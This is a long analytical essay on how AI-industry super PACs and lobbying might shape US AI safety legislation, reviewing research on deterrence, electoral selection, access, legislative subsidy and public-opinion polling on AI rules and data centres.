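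Sledge calculated that by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Their threats may have worked so well that they didn't need to spend more. Claypool gave Sledge a simpler explanation, that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centres and AI systems that nobody asked for. Low spending is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence of deterrence by itself.

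High spending also poses a different problem for the theory. In the model, a group whose threat works never has to carry it out. Donors spent millions against Alex Bores, who wrote a New York safety law, so the prospect of their money had not stopped him. They may have meant to deter the next legislator with a similar bill, who would now find the threat easier to believe.

### Selection

If legislators' views on AI safety are fixed, donors do better to change who holds office. Chamon and Kaplan treat this as the main motive of groups such as the gun lobby and labour organisations, whose issues divide voters and leave candidates little room to change position. AI safety rules might be different, because many candidates had no public position on audits or incident reports before 2025. A candidate who has never thought about revenue thresholds can adopt a new position without offending anyone.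 Exchange and deterrence work best when candidates are uncommitted. As candidates take public positions, donors have more reason to turn to selection.

To influence the law by selecting who gets elected, ads must change the winner, the winner must vote differently than the loser would have, and that difference must affect a law. Suppose a network spends on ten House races and raises its candidate's chance of winning each from 45% to 55%, which would be a large effect for ads. On average it gains one seat out of 435, and one extra vote would rarely decide whether the House passes an AI bill.

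A few legislators draft the bills, chair the committees and know what a safety framework is, so defeating one of them could matter far more than defeating a typical member. Primaries in safe districts also offer donors unusual value, because few people vote in them and the winner is nearly certain to take the seat in November and may then keep it for many years. Sledge found that most of the two networks' primary money went into races whose outcome was in doubt, as one would expect if the donors were trying to influence who gets elected.

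Political money can change the rules by affecting who wins elections, even if it changes no legislator's mind. Researchers who look only for legislators who switched sides after a donation would miss this effect. To measure it, they would have to estimate how the defeated candidate would have voted, and there may be very little evidence of that for a candidate who has never held office.

### Access

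Donors may also get more of officials' time, which is a smaller favour than a vote and easier to give. It is difficult to show that money buys this time, because donors like to give to officials who agree with them, and officials like to meet people who share their views. They would meet often even if donations had no effect on whom officials chose to see.

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House, all from the same party, for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. None had yet cosponsored the bill. In every district, the group had recruited members who had donated to political campaigns. The researchers grouped similar offices in threes. In each group, one office chosen at random received an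 email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors", and the other two received the same request on behalf of "local constituents".

| Most senior person who met the group | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

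The donors got meetings with more important people, though they did not get more meetings. The differences in the second and third rows are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The difference for members themselves is less certain (p = 0.07). The percentages also represent few offices (12.5% is eight and 2.4% is three), so the finding that donors do better is much more certain than the estimate of how much better.

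The treatment was also very mild. The email didn't name the donors, state how much they had given, or claim that any of the money had gone to the member. Kalla and Broockman think someone who hands over a large cheque in person is unlikely to get less access. They leave open why the word "donors" worked. Staff may have hoped for a contribution, wanted to stop the visitors from funding an opponent, or assumed that donors know more about policy.

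Whatever the reason for the difference in access, it does not show that donations change votes. Congress never voted on the chemical bill. Only nine members cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and some of them had never replied to the meeting request. With so few cosponsors, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect on legislators' positions.

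The experiment is also a reason not to assume that access always favours industry. CREDO's donors wanted a stricter rule, and being described as donors helped them get meetings. Public First's funders can presumably get meetings in the same way as Leading the Future's. Access changes the direction of AI safety rules only if one side has more of it, or uses it better, than the other. The lobbyist counts from Tanglis and O'Grady suggest that industry has more.

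Business donors' behaviour suggests that they value access too. In *Money in Exile*, Powell and Grimmer (2016) studied members of Congress who lost their committee seats involuntarily. When a party loses many seats in an election, it gets fewer places on each committee. If few of its members on a particular committee lost or retired, some of the survivors have to leave it (Powell, 2014, presenting an earlier version of the work). These "exiled" members keep their seats in Congress, and presumably their opinions, but lose much of their influence over the industries that the committee oversees.

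Those industries cut their donations to the exiled members and gave instead to the committee's new members from the opposite party. They would have had little reason to do this if they gave because they liked a member's views. Powell and Grimmer conclude that business interests want short-term access to influential legislators. For AI companies, this would mean giving to whoever sits on the committees that handle preemption, whatever their party.

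This is good evidence of why donors give, but little evidence of what they get in return. Companies might pay for access that turns out to be worthless, or pay only because their competitors do. The result is also about contributions to sitting members, and a super PAC that buys ads in an open primary may have other aims.

Access could still matter more for AI safety rules than for most laws. The rules depend on computing thresholds, revenue cut-offs and definitions of an incident, and few members of Congress have staff who can judge them. A company that gets half an hour with a chief of staff could propose a different definition, and the office might accept it in good faith as a technical correction. Campaign money is only one way to get that meeting. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) also examines charitable giving, political connections, public advocacy and the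 mobilisation of employees as channels of corporate influence. A study that compares legislators by the contributions they received would not measure these other channels.

### What lobbying earns

Some researchers study the results of influence rather than how it works. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) compares firms' lobbying spending with their tax rates the following year, using data on all American firms with public financial statements. Firms that spent more paid lower rates. For the average firm that lobbies, a 1% increase in spending was associated with an effective tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower.

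That estimate can't hold for large changes. If it did, a firm could cut its tax rate by 10 to 32 percentage points by increasing its lobbying by 20%. The study is better read as evidence that lobbying and lower taxes go together. The one-year gap makes it less likely that low taxes caused the lobbying, but a third factor could have caused both. A firm that hires better tax advisers, or plans an investment that qualifies for a tax credit, might lobby more this year and pay less tax next year even if Congress ignored its lobbyists. In their survey of lobbying research methods, de Figueiredo and Richter treat this kind of causal inference as one of the field's main difficulties.

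Taxes also differ from safety rules in that a firm can lobby for a narrow tax provision that almost nobody else notices. A frontier developer that wants to remove an audit requirement must usually remove it for its competitors too, while journalists and safety groups are watching. Richter and colleagues' result might carry over to obscure clauses, such as the exact wording of a revenue threshold, but it is a poor guide to whether binding duties exist at all.

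Karam Kang's 2016 study of lobbying over federal energy legislation suggests why companies would lobby even if they rarely expected to win. Kang found that lobbying changed a bill's chances only very slightly, but that this was enough to repay its cost because so much money depended on the outcome. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bill would cost a company $500 million, and that $1 million of lobbying lowers its chance of passing from 50% to 49.5%. The lobbying would change the outcome in only one case in 200, but it would save the company $2.5 million on average, two and a half times what it spent.

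An AI company could therefore rationally spend millions against a safety bill that it has almost no hope of stopping, and the spending would not be evidence that the company controls Congress. Lobbyists also care about more than whether a bill passes. Much of the argument over AI bills concerns what they should contain and which state laws they should override, and a bill can change a great deal on both points while its chance of passage stays the same. An effect as small as the one in the example would be nearly impossible to detect, because researchers would need hundreds or thousands of comparable bills, and Congress has so far produced only a handful on frontier AI.

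## The claim that money amplifies positions already held

Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them. Legislators who receive a lot of industry money will therefore vote the industry's way more often than their colleagues, even if the money changes nobody's vote. Suppose ten of a committee's twenty members oppose yearly audits for AI developers, and an industry super PAC spends money to support exactly those ten. The spending will match the votes perfectly, but those ten members would have voted against audits anyway.

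The economist Jörg Spenkuch raised this doubt with Kellogg Insight (2017) after President Trump decided in favour of energy companies, which had given nearly $1 million to his campaign. Trump had backed the sector since the start of his candidacy, so the donations may not have changed his mind.

Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why donors would pay for support that they could have had for free.

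### Lobbying as a subsidy

Since the 1960s, researchers have found that lobbyists, too, spend most of their time with legislators who already support them, which is odd if they are trying to buy votes or change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) suggests that legislators who already agree with a lobbyist still lack the time to act on their views. A legislator cares about many issues and has a small staff. A lobbyist who works on one issue all year can offer research, draft amendments, speeches and counts of likely votes. The legislator accepts because the help advances their own goal, so neither side has to trust the other to keep a bargain.

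In the model, lobbying adds to a legislator's resources but doesn't change their preferences. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on AI. If a lobbyist does 10 hours of its work, the office divides the time it saves among issues in the same proportions as before, so AI gets one extra hour. An office that already spends 60 hours on AI would give it six extra hours. A lobbyist therefore gets the most from helping the strongest allies.

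In practice the office has to do some of the work, because only a legislator can introduce an amendment or trade favours with colleagues. Hall and Deardorff therefore compare lobbying to a matching grant. If lobbyists contribute an hour for every hour the office spends on AI, the first office might raise its own effort from 10 hours to 15. AI would then get 30 hours of work in total, and the office would spend five fewer hours on some other issue.

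The theory predicts that lobbyists will ignore legislators who oppose them, rarely help undecided ones, and favour allies who can get things done, such as committee chairs. It also explains why legislators meet with groups that have no money for campaigns. Many think tanks and public interest groups brief Congress regularly, though few have a PAC. An AI safety group whose staff can explain a computing threshold can be useful to a legislator's office even if it has never funded a candidate.

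The help is still unequal. Most AI lobbyists work for corporations and their trade groups, so legislators who share the industry's views on AI can probably call on much more outside help than those who want stricter rules. Hall and Deardorff see this as a problem for democracy because some goals get far more work than others, even though each legislator sincerely holds the goals they work for and has done nothing wrong.

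Campaign contributions have a minor role in this account. Hall and Deardorff speculate that a contribution mainly signals to a legislator that the donor shares their aims, or helps the donor's lobbyist get a phone call returned. The access experiment, in which people described as donors met more senior officials, fits the second idea. In Hall and Deardorff's view, the lobbyist uses the meeting to offer help rather than ask for a favour, and the legislator then works harder on a goal they share.

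### Money and effort in committee

An earlier study, *Buying Time* (Hall and Wayman, 1990), did find that contributions were related to how much members took part in three House committees. Hall and Wayman argued that researchers should have been looking at committee work, which is less visible than a floor vote and which members can choose how much of to do, because most members have made up their minds by the time of a public vote on the floor. Moscardelli (2012) repeated the study in Connecticut and concluded that groups give strategically even in a relatively amateur legislature, which is relevant to the state AI laws.

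Hall and Wayman also found that members responded more to organised businesses in their districts than to unorganised voters, even when the voters had strong preferences and the issue was prominent. On that evidence, a popular safety rule could still lose ground in committee if its supporters are not organised.

Hall later became more sceptical about contributions. With Deardorff, he pointed out that the median PAC contribution was well under $1,000, and asked how much of a legislator's time a sensible donor could expect for that. They suspected that contributions would have little direct effect on legislators' effort once researchers accounted for lobbying. The objection based on size is much weaker for super PACs, which can spend millions of dollars on one race.

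### Why donors give so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics if donors could buy policy with it. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) updated the question with newer figures. Candidates, parties and other organisations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. One earlier estimate implied that $192,000 from the sugar industry had bought benefits worth more than $5 billion over five years.

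If returns like that were normal, companies would rush to give more. But 40% of the Fortune 500 had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit of $10,000. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving isn't an investment. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, which is far too little to win any private benefit. They gave for reasons similar to those for giving to charity, such as believing in the cause or being asked by a friend.

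The three also reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the estimates, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. Their own analysis used a score from 0 to 100 for how often each House member voted with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994. Using a common method, they found that an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most two points, while a change in the party holding the seat was associated with a change of more than 30. When they compared each member's scores only with that member's own scores in other years, even the small effect of contributions disappeared.

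That comparison would miss any influence that stayed constant. If a donor won over a new member during the member's first term and gave the same amount in every later election, neither the member's votes nor the donations would change, and the comparison would show no effect. The comparison also covers only votes, whereas most of the work Hall and Deardorff describe takes place before a vote.

Tullock's puzzle partly applies to AI. The AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional seats, while a single company must have spent more than twelve times that, $1 billion, on AI to count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. The explanation based on small donors fits less well, because a few very rich people supply most of Leading the Future's money. They can give out of conviction, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz may well believe that heavy regulation would be bad for the country.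 But their firm also invests in AI companies, so their financial interests favor the same policies as their beliefs, and the size of their gifts doesn't show which motivates them.

### Whether donors profit when their candidate wins

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Spenkuch looked for effects on companies instead of votes. Their study *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), which they summarised for the Cato Institute, examined elections in which a listed company had given to one candidate but not the other. Luck more or less decides the winner of such a race when it is extremely close. If donors get policy in return, shares in companies whose candidate barely won should do better than shares in those whose candidate barely lost.

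Across nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades, the researchers found essentially identical returns for the two groups. The result was the same for Senate and governors' races, for large and small firms, and for elections before and after *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision on independent expenditures. A second test, based on how share prices moved with betting odds during Senate campaigns, gave a consistent result.

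The study rules out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a firm's value when one more candidate who received its PAC money wins office. For a company worth $100 billion, that still allows a gain of up to $300 million, which would be an excellent return on a contribution of a few thousand dollars. The result therefore doesn't show that giving is unprofitable.

*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) reached a very different result by studying close special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections. Firms that had backed the winner gained 1.7% to 6.8% of their value relative to firms that had backed the loser. Special elections make the effect easier to isolate because investors are not reacting to hundreds of other results on the same night. But there are far fewer of them, so a handful of unusual firms could drive the estimate. The larger study is probably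 a better guide to the average effect. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* supports the larger study's result, finding that rulings that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving had no apparent effect on the share prices of the firms concerned.

These results are evidence against exchange, at least as a routine practice. They also limit how much amplification can be worth. If companies give to candidates who already agree with them, they should benefit when those candidates win, even if the money bought nothing. Apparently the benefit of one more such candidate in office is usually too small for investors to notice. The results are not evidence against deterrence, because if a company's threats had already led both candidates to adopt its position, it would do equally well whoever won, and its share price would not react.

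Nobody can repeat the test on Leading the Future's largest donors, because individuals and a venture capital partnership have no share price.

### What happened on 98 lobbying issues

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied a random sample of issues rather than the famous fights that journalists and academics tend to choose, which may not be typical. They picked organisations from federal lobbying reports, with the most active ones most likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

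The study compared whole sides rather than single organisations, since everyone on a side wins or loses together. The side that made larger campaign contributions got its preferred outcome on 47% of issues, and the side that spent more on lobbying did so on 52%. For all eight resources measured, including membership and allies in government, the figure was between 45% and 56%, which is not reliably different from chance.

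Competition explains much of this. When a wealthy group pushes for a change, other wealthy groups often organise against it, and most sides contain both rich and poor members. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in overall resources. On 12 of them, the richer side wanted change and got some on five (42%), close to the rate of about 40% across all issues. On the other seven, the richer side was defending existing policy, which survived on six, compared with about 60% of issues overall. These few cases are weak evidence that money protects existing rules better than it changes them.

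After two years, nothing had changed on almost seven in ten issues. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes one of them, a telephone tax dating from 1898. Telephone companies and nearly 100 business and consumer groups wanted to abolish the tax, and no organised group opposed them. In May 2000 the House passed a repeal bill with only two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and put it off. Supporters then attached the repeal to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next session, the budget surplus that would have paid for the repeal was gone.

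Baumgartner and colleagues warn against concluding that money is harmless. Existing policy may reflect what wealthy groups won in earlier decades, and some issues never get onto the agenda. Their data also predate super PACs.

### Which side needs Congress to act

New federal safety duties require a new statute. So does preemption on the scale the industry wants, since a president cannot displace state laws by executive order without authority from Congress or the Constitution. If Congress usually does nothing, both sides will usually fail to get the statute they want.

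Deadlock in Congress hurts the industry more than it hurts safety groups, for as long as states keep passing strict rules. Safety groups that want federal audits don't get them, but existing state laws stay in force and the groups can keep pushing for laws in other states.

The positions are reversed in a state with no AI safety law. Advocates there must get a bill through both chambers and past the governor, while developers succeed if the bill fails at any stage. The same amount of industry money could therefore look useless in Congress and very effective in a state capital, even if legislators in both places were equally resistant to it.

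The 98 issues give two reasons to be cautious about predicting deadlock. When federal policy did change, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones, so a federal AI law might arrive as a major package after years without one. Presidents also mattered a great deal. Four of the most prominent issues in the sample ended in significant change, and three of those were major presidential initiatives. A determined push from the White House could therefore do more than any super PAC to overcome inertia.

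### How amplification can change the direction of the rules

Amplification can change what the law requires, though some people find it reassuring because it involves no corruption and no changed votes. Suppose a chamber of 100 members needs 60 votes to pass a bill and has time for only one AI bill this year. One bill would require developers to pay for yearly audits, and another would override state laws and require no audits. Sixty-five members would vote for either bill rather than pass nothing, and the leaders will schedule whichever is ready first.

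Each bill takes 1,000 hours of staff work. The audit bill's sponsors can spend 60 hours a week on it and the preemption bill's sponsors 50, so the audit bill would be ready in about 17 weeks and the preemption bill in 20. Lobbyists then give the preemption bill's sponsors another 25 hours of help a week, and their bill is ready in just over 13 weeks and passes. Every member has voted as they would have without the lobbyists, so a researcher who studied the votes would find no influence, even though the country has lost its state laws without getting audits.

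If safety groups also gave the audit bill's sponsors 25 hours a week, that bill would be ready in under 12 weeks and would pass instead. In this example, the preemption bill passes only if its sponsors get over 10 more hours of help a week than the audit bill's sponsors. Two evenly matched networks of donors might therefore cancel each other out, while a large gap in lobbying could decide which bill passes. The example depends on floor time being scarce, as it was for the telephone tax.

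Money can also make opponents less active. Hall and Deardorff describe what might happen if a campaign made parents care more about air pollution. Legislators who already favoured clean air would work harder for it. Those who opposed stricter standards might still vote against them, but would put less effort into the fight because they would not want voters to trace the harm from pollution back to them.

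Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed a lobbyist who had seen a politician make less effort for a different reason. The politician, a close ally, had voted the lobbyist's way on a bill but "did not twist arms". The lobbyist believed that the politician was hoping to raise money from business, particularly high-tech companies, and didn't want to lead a fight against them. If so, the prospect of donations deprived the lobbyist's side of a leader without changing a vote. This is one person's interpretation of an ally's motives, but neither voting records nor donation records would reveal this kind of influence.

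### Divisions over AI that are older than the super PACs

Politicians were already divided over AI safety rules when Leading the Future launched in August 2025. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill passed by his own party's legislators. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. New York's legislature had passed its AI safety bill in June. Super PACs founded later cannot have caused any of these decisions, although the industry was already lobbying heavily.

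Amplification is a plausible explanation whenever a network supports someone with a record from before August 2025. If a legislator opposed preemption that summer and Public First helped them in 2026, the position came before the money. The same is true of a legislator who had already argued for a single national standard and later received help from Leading the Future. To show that the money changed such a person's mind, a researcher would have to find a difference between what they said before the spending and what they did after it.

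The spending against Alex Bores is harder to explain this way. Hall and Deardorff point out that a lobbyist cannot take resources away from an opponent's office, so their theory gives no reason to spend money on opponents. Donors who pay for such attacks must be trying to change who holds office or to deter politicians from taking similar positions.

Hall and Deardorff also accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change positions. They expect this when a legislator has weak views on the issue, a public vote is coming, and the outcome is in doubt. On most issues these conditions rarely occur together, because most legislators settled their positions long ago. AI may be an exception, because many members of Congress have not yet settled theirs and a few of them could decide a close Senate vote. Donors would have more reason to court or threaten those members than to help legislators who already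 agree with them. If a candidate had no public position before 2025, no earlier record can show whether the money followed their views or shaped them.

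## The claim that public opinion limits what money can buy

A legislator who has not taken a position on AI safety rules has to consider voters as well as donors. If many voters care about the issue, siding with an unpopular industry could lose more votes than the industry's ads win back. If few voters follow the issue, the legislator can please the donor with little risk of losing votes. On this view, the influence of money depends on salience, which is how much attention voters give an issue, whatever their opinion of it.

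### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper (2011) developed this argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, which compares the politics of hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers care a great deal about takeover rules, but almost no one else does, and managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians deferred to their expertise, business people sat on the informal committees that did much of the drafting, and journalists had few other knowledgeable sources. Managers found it harder to get their way on executive pay, which angers voters.

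These advantages shrink as the public pays more attention to an issue. Parties see a chance to win votes on it, reporters look for critics, and a minister who defers to the industry has to defend that in public. Business can still win, but it needs allies and a case that voters accept.

In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith studied issues from 1953 to 1996 on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had taken a position, which he treated as a sign that business was united. He found that the outcomes followed public opinion and election results. But the issues that unite business also tend to be ideological and prominent. Narrow favours for one industry attract much less attention, so his finding gives little reason to think that public opinion limits those too.

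AI safety rules have both visible and obscure parts. Voters can learn from a headline that Congress wants to override state laws. It is much harder to interest them in whether a developer counts as large at $50 million or $500 million of revenue. If Culpepper is right, public opinion should protect safety duties themselves, and the states' power to write them, better than it protects thresholds and definitions. Industry should also get more of what it wants after a law passes, when officials are working out the details.

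Salience is also a limited check on political money because it gives legislators a reason to be seen acting, and a weak bill with "safety" in its title might satisfy most voters.

### Whose preferences predict policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), is the best-known evidence that ordinary voters have little influence. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people supported a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and recorded which powerful interest groups were for and against the change.

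Taken alone, the preferences of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well. When Gilens and Page put them into one statistical model with those of affluent people and interest groups, the coefficient for middle-income people fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. Business groups also had a larger coefficient than groups with mass membership.

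Three replies used the same data or the same reasoning. Peter Enns (2015) argued that middle-income people can get what they want even if officials listen only to affluent people, because the two groups tend to rank policies in the same order. Suppose 80% of middle-income people and 70% of affluent people support safety audits, while 50% and 40%, respectively, support a ban on new models. Officials who listened to either group would choose audits. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that the model could understate the influence of middle-income people, and noted that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two income groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, affluent people got their way 53% of the time and middle-income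 people 47%.

These replies weaken the claim that the rich rule alone, but they do much less to weaken the finding on interest groups, which is more relevant to AI money. The sample also favours public opinion in one respect, because pollsters rarely ask about the obscure clauses where Culpepper expects business to do best.

Gilens and Page found that when 80% of the public wanted a policy change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Public opinion is therefore likely to do more to keep Congress from overriding state AI laws than to get new federal AI requirements passed.

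### Support for safety rules

Large majorities of Americans want AI safety rules, though pollsters have asked about them in very different ways. Gallup made people choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI as fast as possible (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers independent safety standards, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives that poll's sample size. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether people want more or less regulation. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents an AP-NORC poll on the pace of development, a topic Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also covers.

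| Topic of the question | When and whom | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 2025, U.S. adults | 80% agree (88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and of independents) | Vigers and Lall |
| Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll; EconoTimes |
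| More or less regulation of AI | October 2026, Americans nationally | 66% more, 12% less (more: 74% of Democrats, 56% of independents, 61% of Republicans) | Navigator Research |
| Pace of AI development | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | 64% too quick (76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans) | Labow |
| Pace of AI development | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | 63% too quick, 2% too slow | Pew Research Center |

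Other surveys had similar results. In a May Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that majorities across party lines thought government had not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News (*Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*).

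Gallup's and Navigator's questions gave quite different results, especially among independents and Republicans. Gallup found that 79% of each group wanted to keep safety rules, while Navigator found that only 56% of independents and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. The polls were about a year apart, but support for more regulation rose six points on Navigator's own question between December 2025 and October 2026, so time should have narrowed the gap. The wording is a likelier explanation. "Safety" is a more attractive word than "regulation", and a person can want to keep the present rules without wanting new ones.

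The sponsors had different interests too. Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States ahead in technology. Navigator is a progressive project that also advises on political messaging. Gallup found higher support for rules, even though its partner is the sponsor more worried about losing the AI race, so it is hard to dismiss these majorities as the result of polls that safety advocates paid for.

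It is less clear which rules people want, because Gallup did not ask about specific ones. In its survey, 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but 54% thought the government should write them and 53% thought companies should write a shared set together, so some people must have chosen both. An industry code of conduct would therefore satisfy part of the majority, even though the headline figure looks like support for binding law.

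Independent testing has firmer support. In the same survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to test its own. When Navigator let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts and 33% a new federal agency. Of the duties in the FRONTIER Act, assessment by a licensed outside organisation best matches these answers.

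Voters may want AI rules and still doubt the people who would enforce them. Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency had changed parties between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the administration rather than the idea of regulation.

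### Preemption, and how a question can decide the answer

None of these figures measures support for preemption. Someone who wants strict rules might prefer one strong national law to fifty state laws, or might want states to stay free to regulate because they expect little from Congress.

Groups on each side describe preemption in ways that encourage different answers from the public. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative organisation that campaigns against preemption, commissioned a YouGov poll in late 2025 about using the annual defence bill to stop states from regulating AI. Opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one, with many people unsure. Leading the Future talks about "a national regulatory framework", which leaves out the loss of state power and sounds like more regulation.

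A person could consistently tell one pollster that the country should have a single national standard for AI safety and tell another that Congress should not block states from enforcing their own AI safety laws. A federal floor, which state laws could exceed, would satisfy both preferences. Each side could then publish a majority for its position, although neither pollster asked whether the federal standard should be a floor or a ceiling, which is what Congress has to decide.

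A fairer question would be whether people would accept a specific federal duty in exchange for giving up specific state duties. Few voters know what the California or New York law requires, so their opinions on this are probably weakly held, and money might help either side persuade them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the 2025 proposal to ban state enforcement, but that proposal offered little in return. The vote is a weaker guide to how senators would treat a bill that combines preemption with yearly audits.

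### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

High public support for AI rules will not worry legislators much if nobody votes on the issue. Estimates of AI's salience range from 6% to 35%, mainly because the questions differ. The lowest comes from Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff.

| Question | Who answered, and when | AI | For comparison | Source |
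|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three issues that will matter most to voters | Senior congressional staff, April 2026 | 6% (AI or data centres) | Inflation and cost of living 93% | Punchbowl News |
| The five issues on which the president and Congress should focus | Americans nationally, October 2026 | 21% | Inflation and cost of living 61% | Navigator Research |
| Issues among the most important in deciding one's vote | 1,119 adults, 8–12 October 2026 (AP-NORC) | 35% | Economy 85% | EconoTimes |
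| Issues that are "extremely important" to one's vote for Congress | Registered voters, 1–19 October 2026 (Gallup) | 30% (data centre construction) | Situation in Iran 47% | EconoTimes |

A person who has to choose three issues will leave out many that they care about, so the percentages in the table are weak evidence of change over time. Navigator's repeated question is a better measure of that change. The share of respondents who put AI in their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. By then AI was level with crime and taxes, though jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%) remained far ahead.

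Gallup and Pew also found the economy at the top of voters' concerns (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*; Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). After the vote, Athena Smith wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that AI had rarely been the headline issue of the campaign.

Legislators respond to what they believe voters care about. In April, the Punchbowl survey found that their senior staff, both Democrats (7%) and Republicans (5%), thought very few voters would base their vote on AI. An office that believed this had little reason to fear the public when it negotiated over a safety bill, but by October it would have seen different polls.

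Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% thought neither could do a good job. A party that believed it could win over that 39% would have an incentive to propose stricter rules. Until then, a voter who cares about safety rules may see little difference between the candidates, and the issue will affect few votes however many people rank it highly.

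### What the data centre votes measured

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

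Commentators disagreed about what the voters had meant. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributed the results to anger over utility bills and pollution, and said they continued a campaign that Black environmental organisers had run for years. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also emphasised electricity costs, along with local control and the speed of AI's expansion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) focused on public money. In Texas, where the sales tax exemption for data centres could cost a projected $3.3 billion, an organiser told Ruddock that rural people connected the subsidies with the closure of their schools. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, took the results as a reason to investigate technology companies and predicted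 a flood of subpoenas for their chief executives.

Most of these grievances are unrelated to catastrophic risk. A county that refuses planning permission for a data centre does not require any AI developer to write a safety framework, report an incident or hire an auditor. The 40 results did not change safety rules on any of the four dimensions of direction.

Opposition to AI data centres could be a sign of demand for safety rules, if the same people want both. Quinnipiac's September poll found that 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 86% supported independent safety standards. At least 58% must therefore hold both views (86 + 72 − 100), but about 62% would hold both if the two opinions were unrelated (0.86 × 0.72). The overlap might therefore reflect only that both positions are popular, rather than a political movement. Pollsters could settle this by reporting whether opponents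 of data centres support safety standards more often than other respondents do.

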